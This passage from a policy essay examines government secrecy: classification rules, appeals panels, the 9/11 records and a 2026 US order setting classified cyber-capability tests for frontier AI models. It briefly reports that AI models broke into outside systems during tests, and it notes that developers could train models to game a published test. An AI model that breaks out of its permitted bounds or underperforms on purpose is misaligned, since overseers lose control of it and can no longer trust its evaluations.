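Sean Gorman's map of American fibre-optic cables is a harder case. Gorman, a George Mason University student, had used public sources to show which businesses depended on which cables, and his work appeared only in general summaries. An attacker could have used the map to cut off a bank or a stock exchange, but a company could also have used it to check whether its backup line ran through the same tunnel as its main one.

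Officials who saw Gorman's map in 2003 thought it should stay secret. Richard Clarke, who had recently left his post as a White House cybersecurity adviser, told the *Washington Post* that Gorman should hand in the work, get his grade and then burn it. Clarke no longer had any power over Gorman, so his remark was only an opinion. But serving officials had some influence over the university, because federal money paid for the research programme that supported the work.

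Nobody has produced evidence that an official threatened that money. The request wasn't secret either, since national newspapers covered it. Under *Vullo*, Gorman would probably have had a weak case. The government could also have attached conditions to the funding in advance, within the limits on such conditions, and he would at least have known the restrictions before he began.

The sign in doubt is whether the officials could be refused safely. The university could probably have refused at some risk to future grants, but Gorman depended on the university for his degree. Such pressure can work even when no official has direct power over the author.

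Gorman may have been content with the result. He got his doctorate and founded a mapping company, which later took money from In-Q-Tel, an investment fund that works for the CIA. But someone who had objected might have done much the same, so we can't tell from his later success whether he had a real choice.

### The June 2026 order on AI models

The American government's dealings with AI companies in 2026 raise the same question on a much larger scale. They began with a real security problem. Claude Mythos Preview could already find serious flaws in important software, and other companies were likely to have similar models soon.

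On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives its aims as strengthening cybersecurity, protecting critical infrastructure and keeping the United States ahead in AI. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), agencies would develop a classified test of how well models can attack computers. The director of the NSA would decide which models were capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Agencies would also design a voluntary framework that allowed developers to

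- ask whether an unreleased model was covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners"
- help the government choose those partners, which would get the model early so that they could improve the security of critical infrastructure.

Like coordinated disclosure, this would give defenders a head start. There is also a good reason to classify the test itself, because a published list of the most dangerous hacking skills could help attackers choose a model, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it.

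The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model. This offers limited protection, because officials keep their powers under other laws, such as export controls, and the order gives nobody a right to enforce the statement in court. Heath (2026) argues in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the order relies on broad executive discretion and is meant to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

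Critics disagreed from the start about whether the plan was too weak or too strong. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) complained that the order built much of what a mandatory review would need but ruled out making review mandatory. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that a voluntary system would have gaps if major developers declined to take part. The online commentary *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* predicted that leading companies would have no real choice about taking part, though it welcomed the shorter review period of 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft.

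### Two suspended models and a delayed launch

The Trump administration next reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre for AI, to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. The claim comes from a *Wall Street Journal* story based on unnamed sources, which Hsiao (2026) relayed on June 10 in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*.

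If the story is true, the halt was secrecy rather than coercion. CAISI is part of the government, and the First Amendment doesn't require an agency to publish its findings. The administration might have had a security reason, since a report on which model is best at breaking into computers could guide attackers as well as customers. But without such reports, outsiders have less evidence to judge whether a restriction on a particular model is justified.

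Two days later the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order* that officials ordered the company to limit foreign access, and Anthropic suspended both models. An order about foreigners can easily close a service to everyone, because a company may be unable to tell which users are foreign.

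The order was a legal command, so Anthropic's compliance was not voluntary, but the government's motive is disputed. The Congressional Research Service describes the suspended model as one with advanced cyber capabilities, which fits the government's stated concern. But the Defense Department had been in a dispute with Anthropic since February and was trying to label the company a "supply chain risk". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a libertarian research group, said in *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) that the administration's priority seemed to have become "taking down Anthropic". That is his interpretation, and no published document shows that officials meant the order as a punishment.

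On June 26, two weeks after the export controls, OpenAI announced that it had shown its GPT-5.6 models to the government in advance and that, "at their request", it would first release them to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) quotes both statements, so the request is well documented. The end of the restriction is known only from news reports. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

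Officials restricted Anthropic's models with an older legal power and OpenAI's with a request, before the government's voluntary framework existed. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, mistakenly writes that the government had used this "voluntary" system to shape the release of two leading models within weeks. Without a framework in place, the government's conduct looks more improvised, and OpenAI had no written rules to consult when it decided how to answer.

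### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished its AI framework but wouldn't release the text. The framework itself was unclassified, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), although the tests and the thresholds that decide which models are covered were classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, so the companies with the most at stake knew roughly what was in it, unlike their smaller competitors and the public.

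This secrecy is hard to defend on security grounds. Publishing the tests might help an attacker, but it is difficult to see how revealing the length of a review, or whether a company can withdraw from one, would do so. If those details were dangerous, officials could have classified them. Several senators wrote to ask for information. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms on secret safety measures*, reported that lawmakers were criticising an "ad-hoc" strategy while technology companies offered ideas that would let their federal contracts continue.

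In early September Protect Democracy, an organisation that campaigns against abuses of presidential power, sued federal agencies for the text of the undisclosed framework. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported the suit and the allegation that the secrecy might be hiding corruption. Nobody has published evidence that it is, and the text would help to show whether the allegation has any basis. No court appears to have ruled on the suit by early December.

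On October 9 the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised the order for letting the NSA director both set the standard for covered models and decide which ones meet it, with no outside reviewer to catch mistakes. The order also gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Early access to a powerful model is valuable, so an official who chooses the partners can use it to reward friends as well as to help protect institutions such as hospitals.

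Four days later the framework was still unpublished. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...*, wrote that nobody outside knew which models it covered, who had access to it or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The framework appears to have remained unpublished in early December. By then Anthropic was back on the market with a newer public model, Claude Fable 5.2, released in November.

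### Whether an AI company can refuse

Conner also wrote the August article for the Center for American Progress, a liberal research group, so the two pieces do not independently support the claim that the United States now has a licensing system in all but name. But people with different politics have reached the same conclusion. An essay from *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, which generally favours light regulation, called the programme "de facto involuntary" after OpenAI limited its launch. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) likewise described OpenAI as acting under pressure from the administration.

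The government clearly has power over these companies, since it can restrict their exports and is a large customer. It is less clear whether officials implied a penalty when they asked OpenAI to limit its launch. Neither OpenAI nor the government has described one.

An unspoken penalty can still decide what a company does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a limited launch costs a company $100 million in lost sales and that a suspension like Anthropic's would cost it $2 billion. If refusing the request raises the chance of a suspension by r, the company should comply whenever

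r × $2 billion > $100 million

which means whenever r is above 5%. Before June 12 a company might have put r at 1% and refused. After seeing a competitor suspended, it might put r at 20% and comply with exactly the same request, even if the official who makes it is perfectly polite.

That doesn't settle whether the request was unlawful. Under *Vullo*, the company's fear must be reasonable given what officials said and did. If they suspended Anthropic's models because the models were dangerous, and would have allowed a safer model regardless of what its maker said, then OpenAI could refuse with little to fear, provided GPT-5.6 was safe. If they suspended the models to show what happens to companies that don't cooperate, the later request carried a threat. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might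 have done the same. The security concern also became more credible over the summer, when companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests.

A company that sued would have a second problem, because *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* protect speech, and a model's weights may not count as speech. A court could therefore decide that officials had pressured OpenAI and still find no violation. The company would have a much better case if officials made release conditional on the model avoiding certain political opinions. The Center for American Progress worries that officials could make such demands in secret, but it doesn't report any.

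The leading companies have little reason to bring such a case. Like Silverstein, each may lose less by complying than by fighting, especially if its competitors face the same delay. Under *Murthy*, a user or small business that wanted the model sooner would have to prove that the government, not the company's own caution, had caused the delay. OpenAI's public statement would help prove this, but a company that complied quietly would leave no such evidence.

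No major developer is publicly known to have refused such a request and released its model anyway, so outsiders cannot say what would happen to one that did. Part of the answer might be in the framework. If it allows a developer to decline the review, forbids agencies to hold that against the company and sets a deadline after which the company can go ahead, it would be much like the cryptographers' arrangement of 1981. The cryptographers, however, could read the terms of their arrangement before deciding whether to submit a paper.

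## Safeguards against abuse by a classifying agency

Even a government that relied mostly on voluntary norms would classify some information about hazards. Its officials could use that power to hide an accident or avoid a lawsuit, so they need rules limiting what they may keep secret, and someone outside the agency must be able to overrule them. American officials already work under most of the usual safeguards, so it is possible to see how each one fails.

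### Rules for the official who classifies

A published list of narrow categories stops officials from classifying whatever they find inconvenient. The eight categories in the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) are public but broad. One covers "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security", which could describe much research on disease or computing. A list limited to a few kinds of weapon design would be harder to abuse, but it might miss a danger nobody had foreseen.

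Officials can also get around any list by withholding a document without classifying it. The White House's unpublished AI framework is unclassified, so the order sets no expiry date for its secrecy, and nobody can take it to the panel that hears appeals about classified documents.

Written reasons are meant to make an official think before he classifies a document and to give a reviewer something to check. The order requires him to put his name or a personal identifier on the document, with a concise reason. But the reason need only cite one of the eight categories, and he can omit the reason if it would itself reveal a secret. An official who wanted to hide a crash report could comply by writing "military operations". He must be able to describe the damage he expects from disclosure, but he doesn't have to put the description in writing, where an expert could test it.

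Section 1.7 of the order bans the abuses directly. Officials may not classify information in order to

- conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error
- prevent embarrassment to a person, organisation or agency
- restrain competition
- prevent or delay the release of information that national security doesn't require them to protect.

President Reagan's 1982 order had nearly the same list, but it applied only to the decision to classify. The current ban also covers keeping information classified and failing to declassify it. An official who inherits a properly classified secret must therefore declassify it if its release would now cause only embarrassment. An official who knowingly or negligently breaks the ban can face the same disciplinary penalties as someone who leaks a secret.

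The ban depends on motive, which is hard to prove. Embarrassing facts often share a document with real secrets, so an official can cite the secrets as the reason for classifying it. Another rule helps by requiring agencies to mark which parts of a document are secret. If the Air Force had done this with the report in *Reynolds*, it would have had to explain what was secret about the missing heat shields. But the official's own agency decides on any punishment, and its head may have wanted the information kept secret.

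Automatic expiry limits how long any abuse can last. The order declassifies records of permanent historical value at the end of their 25th year, even if nobody has reviewed them. Agency heads can exempt nine kinds of information, such as the names of human sources, and can ask to keep some of it secret beyond 50 or 75 years. The appeals panel can refuse these exemptions. The main weakness is that 25 years is longer than most careers, so an official who hides a mistake can expect to retire before the records are released.

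### The oversight office and the appeals panel

The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, has supervised the US classification system since 1978. Its director can inspect agencies, act on complaints from anyone inside or outside government, and require an agency to declassify information that it classified in violation of the executive order on classification. The agency can appeal to the president, and the information stays secret during the appeal.

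The Information Security Oversight Office inspected five agencies in fiscal 2024. Four of them mainly used other agencies' secrets and created few of their own, so the inspections revealed little about the agencies that classify most. The inspectors read 161 classified documents and found errors in 34% of them, most often a missing list of sources. Inspections like these detect careless marking more easily than a false reason for secrecy.

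The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) can overrule an agency's decision to keep a document classified. Anyone who asks an agency to declassify a document, and loses an appeal within the agency, can then appeal to ISCAP. The panel dates from 1995, and its members come from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, the office that oversees the intelligence agencies, and the staff of the national security adviser. The CIA can add a voting member when the panel considers CIA secrets.

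The panel has often ruled against agencies. FAS's *ISCAP to Provide Increased Disclosure of Its Decisions* gives the panel's early record, and ISOO's annual report gives its record for a more recent year.

| Period | Documents | Declassified in full | Declassified in part | Kept secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 to about 2012 | 1,195 | 291 (24%) | 477 (40%) | 427 (36%) |
| Fiscal 2024 | 33 | 20 (61%) | 6 (18%) | 7 (21%) |

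This record is good evidence that agencies keep old secrets too long, but weaker evidence about how many new ones are unjustified. FAS goes a little too far in taking it as evidence that routine classification is often poor. People tend to appeal when they think they can win, and many of the documents are decades old, such as a set from 1961 about Laos. An official may have been right to classify a document that no longer needs to be secret.

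The panel is also slow. In fiscal 2024 it decided 14 appeals while about 1,200 were waiting, and at that rate clearing the backlog would take more than 85 years. On August 31, 2026, it released 38 documents from the files of an assistant director of the FBI under J. Edgar Hoover, according to ISOO (2026). The appeal for those documents is numbered 2008-026, which suggests that it dates from 2008.

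LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) describes other faults. A small group of researchers files most of the appeals, which limits the questions the panel gets to answer. The panel publishes no real explanation of its decisions, and agencies haven't treated them as precedents, so people must appeal again for the same kind of information.

In August 2026 ISOO tried to fix some of this with a notice that makes the panel's decisions precedents, which agencies must write into their classification guides (ISOO, 2026). The panel's staff will check that they do, according to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). Because officials follow those guides in most of their decisions, one good ruling could affect many later ones.

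The other main change is less promising. The panel can now send back appeals that were filed because an agency missed a deadline, which make up more than half of those waiting. An agency that ignored a request for a year gets another year to answer it, and the notice sets no penalty for missing the second deadline.

### Judges and Congress

The executive order gives outsiders no right to sue, but the Freedom of Information Act does. The act lets agencies withhold secret records only if the records are "in fact properly classified" (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Exemption 1*). A judge can therefore check whether an agency followed the order, and can read the records in private. This puts people who request records in a much better position than the widows in *Reynolds*. But judges usually accept an official's explanation if it sounds plausible, because they don't feel qualified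 to predict damage to national security.

Requesters must also know enough about the records to describe them, and an agency can refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists if its existence is itself secret. People who sue temporarily lose access to ISCAP, because the panel won't consider an appeal while the issue is before a court, or for two years after a court has reviewed the information.

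The president can overrule both ISOO's orders and ISCAP's decisions, and may be the person who wants the information hidden. The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025) describes how Congress can get around this. The intelligence committee of either chamber can vote to disclose classified information it holds. If the president objects within five days, the full chamber can decide.

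This power can serve party politics as well as the public. In 2018 the House committee's Republican majority used it to release a memo accusing the FBI of misleading a surveillance court. President Trump did not want to object, so the vote didn't test whether Congress would override a president.

### Insiders, published counts and compensation

People with access to a secret are the most likely to notice that an agency is misusing it. The order encourages them to challenge a classification they think is wrong, forbids retaliation and lets them appeal to ISCAP. In fiscal 2024 the panel received one such appeal, from someone at the NSA. It upheld the classification but told the agency to mark more precisely which parts were secret.

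Millions of people hold security clearances, so one appeal in a year suggests either that few use the procedure or that agencies settle most challenges themselves. The procedure protects only people who complain through official channels. Even they may doubt that protection, since a manager can deny them a promotion without giving the real reason.

Published counts of classification decisions are meant to expose habitual overclassification. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) no longer publishes totals for the whole government, and instead counts the people who have original classification authority. One agency had given that authority to four people, none of whom had used it in nearly 15 years. Document counts can be inflated. Another agency reported creating hundreds of classified documents, but most were replies to emails or forwarded copies.

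Outside reviewers could check a random sample of each agency's classified documents and publish the share that shouldn't be secret. This would be more useful than a count of classification decisions, which can't identify individual abuses or measure how many decisions were wrong. Publishing the share would make an agency look worse for hiding harmless documents, which would give its officials a reason to release them.

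Compensation makes secrecy cost the government money. An inventor who obeys a secrecy order can claim compensation, but the executive order provides none for a scientist whose government-funded paper an agency classifies. People harmed by secrecy may also deserve payment. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments recommended compensation where officials had tried to conceal the government's part in an experiment to avoid liability or embarrassment, according to the American Institute of Physics. In 1996 the government agreed to pay $4.8 million in the cases of 12 people whom doctors had injected with plutonium or uranium about fifty years earlier.

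Compensation can encourage secrecy if it covers only the original harm. Suppose that telling the truth would cost an agency L in damages, and that a cover-up has a chance e of failing. If the agency then pays the same L, the cover-up costs it e × L on average, which is less than L. Honesty is cheaper only if there is an extra penalty for concealment, X, large enough that

e × (L + X) > L

If the chance of exposure is 20%, the further penalty for hiding the facts must be more than four times the damages to deter an agency from hiding them. An agency that faced $1 million in damages would need to face a further penalty of more than $4 million. Even that may not deter the officials who decide, because the Treasury usually pays. A penalty charged to the agency's own budget would probably work better.

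### The 9/11 Commission's records

The Public Interest Declassification Board, which Congress created in 2000, can only give advice. The president appoints five of its nine members and congressional leaders appoint four. Under the U.S. Code, some of the board's recommendations to agency heads become public after 60 days, so an agency that ignores them may at least face questions.

In 2004 the 9/11 Commission asked for its records to be made public as far as possible. But neither the commission nor the head of the National Archives had legal authority to declassify them, as the Public Interest Declassification Board explains in *High-Priority 9/11 Records* (2026). In 2021 the Board recommended that the president release them. A redacted account of the commission's interview with President Bush and Vice President Cheney came out in 2022.

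In May 2026, the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) warned that keeping two important sets of records largely secret "raises serious concerns about transparency, accountability, and public trust". One was a 7,000-word summary of what the president's daily intelligence briefings contained about al-Qaeda and related subjects in the three years before the September 11 attacks. The other was a collection of interviews with senior officials. Long secrecy doesn't prove abuse, since the briefings drew on sensitive sources, but the Board had no power to make anyone justify it.

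The Board wrote to President Trump on June 30. The National Security Council then told ISCAP to review the records, and on September 11, the 25th anniversary of the attacks, the government released the summary and interviews with five officials. The CIA (2026) released 71 related briefing items the same day. *Long-Sought 9/11 Records Now Declassified and Available to the Public* (Public Interest Declassification Board, 2026) doesn't list the interviews with President Clinton and Vice President Gore among those newly released.

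The Board calls the summary's release a direct result of its 2022 appeal to ISCAP. But that appeal had waited four years when the White House took an interest. The Board's advice worked when a president wanted to follow it, on an anniversary when releasing the records was popular and nearly all the officials concerned had left office. Such advice would be much weaker against a president who was hiding his own government's mistakes.

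### What AI has done so far

Agencies don't have enough people to review everything they have classified. In fiscal 2024 they reported the equivalent of 1,384 full-time staff working on declassification, of whom only 97 handled requests that can be appealed to ISCAP.

The State Department began using AI in 2022 to help review old diplomatic cables, and released the first records reviewed this way in late 2023. By June 2024, the process had covered 450,000 cables. According to the Board's annual report, CIA staff demonstrated several tools in July 2025 for speeding up their own reviews, and a research laboratory was testing models on real data.

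These projects show that AI can help an agency process a large volume of similar documents, but neither ISOO's report nor the Board's says how often the software makes mistakes. Even a low error rate could matter, because wrongly releasing one cable in 1,000 would mean 450 mistaken releases out of 450,000, and none could be reversed.

A model trained on officials' past decisions may learn their excessive caution, and it can't determine from a document alone why an official classified it. AI could still help to expose abuse, for example by finding a fact that is secret in one file and public in another, or by finding every document that a new ISCAP ruling affects.

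### Testing the safeguards on the 1947 decision

In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission kept the Chicago report on the plutonium injections secret because it feared a lawsuit and bad publicity. The case is a good test of safeguards because the officials wrote down their reasons. The table lists what each safeguard might have done if it had existed then.

| Safeguard | Would it have stopped the decision? | How officials could have evaded it |
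|---|---|---|
| Narrow published categories | Probably, if they covered only weapon secrets | By stretching a broad category |
| Written reasons | Probably not | By citing a category and not mentioning the lawsuit |
| Ban on hiding wrongdoing or embarrassment | Only if somebody outside the commission enforced it | By keeping the real motive out of the file |
| Automatic expiry | No, but it could have shortened the secrecy | By choosing the longest period |
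| Appeal to an outside panel | Probably, if somebody appealed | By exaggerating the danger |
| Review by judges | No | They had no need to, since the patients didn't know what to ask for |
| Protected challenges by insiders | Probably, with an outside panel | By limiting who saw the report |
| Published counts | No | They had no need to |
| Compensation | Perhaps, with a heavy penalty for concealment | By betting that nobody would find out |

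Published categories would have helped. The advisory committee's report, on the Department of Energy's website, notes that officials didn't let the public see some of the basic principles that separated open information from secret information. Outsiders therefore couldn't point out when an official had broken them.

Officials would surely have been less candid if they had expected an outsider to read their reasons. But a false reason would have been easier to challenge than no reason, because they would have had to explain what an enemy could learn from how two patients excreted plutonium.

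The ban in section 1.7 doesn't mention lawsuits, so an official might have argued that avoiding liability was different from hiding a violation of law or preventing embarrassment. But the last item on the ban's list would still have applied, because it covers any information that doesn't need protection for national security.

A 25-year limit on classification would have made almost no difference, since the full account of the injections became available in 1971 anyway. A ten-year limit would have declassified the Chicago report in 1957, when some of the patients were still alive and they or their families might have been able to sue.

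The most promising combination is the ban, protection for insiders who challenge a classification, and a panel with the power to enforce both. Argonne's declassification officer and two of its division directors had access to the report and saw no harm in releasing it, but their request went back to the commission that had already refused. A panel outside the commission would not have had to fear a lawsuit and would probably have ruled for them.

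There are two reasons for doubt. The scientists might have been unwilling to bypass their employer, regardless of the rules. The Justice Department, which defends the government in lawsuits, also has a seat on today's panel. A member whose department would have to defend the lawsuit should not vote on whether to release the evidence.

### Whether outside review spreads the secret

Agencies can object that every outside reviewer is one more person who might leak a secret or handle it carelessly. The usual reply is that a few reviewers with security clearances and no stake in the agency add very little risk. Whether that is true depends on how many people already know the secret.

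As an invented example, suppose each person who knows a secret has a 1-in-1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year. If 1,000 people know it, the chance of a leak that year is 63.2%, and adding five reviewers raises it to only 63.4%. If ten people know it, adding five reviewers raises the chance from 1.0% to 1.5%. That is still small, but for a weapon that could kill millions of people, an extra half a percentage point every year is a serious added risk.

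Closely held secrets can therefore still be reviewed, but by fewer people. In the example, a single reviewer would raise the chance of a leak from 1.0% to 1.1%. For "special access programs", which have tighter controls than ordinary secrets, the executive order already lets an agency head limit ISOO's access to its director and one other employee, or in extreme cases to the director alone.

Reviewers can also often work without seeing the most dangerous details. A reviewer of the 1947 decision would have needed the medical report and the memos about lawsuits, but not the design of a bomb. The records that officials are most tempted to hide, such as accident reports and evidence of unlawful experiments, would seldom help anyone build a weapon.

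A reviewer might also release something dangerous because he doesn't understand it, and nobody could undo that mistake. ISCAP's rules reduce this risk by keeping information secret while an agency appeals to the president. The panel's members are mostly national security officials, though, so a dispute about a pathogen would need scientists with clearances as well. The new review board for life sciences research already combines officials with outside experts.

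Reviewers with no stake in secrecy are hard to find. Most members of the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) come from departments that classify a great deal themselves, yet the panel has overruled an agency, at least in part, on most of the documents it has considered. This suggests that reviewers can come from agencies that rely on secrecy, as long as the document under review would not embarrass their own agency. No outsider checks the NSA director's decisions about which AI models the June 2026 order covers, but a small panel with security clearances could review them without publishing the secret tests.
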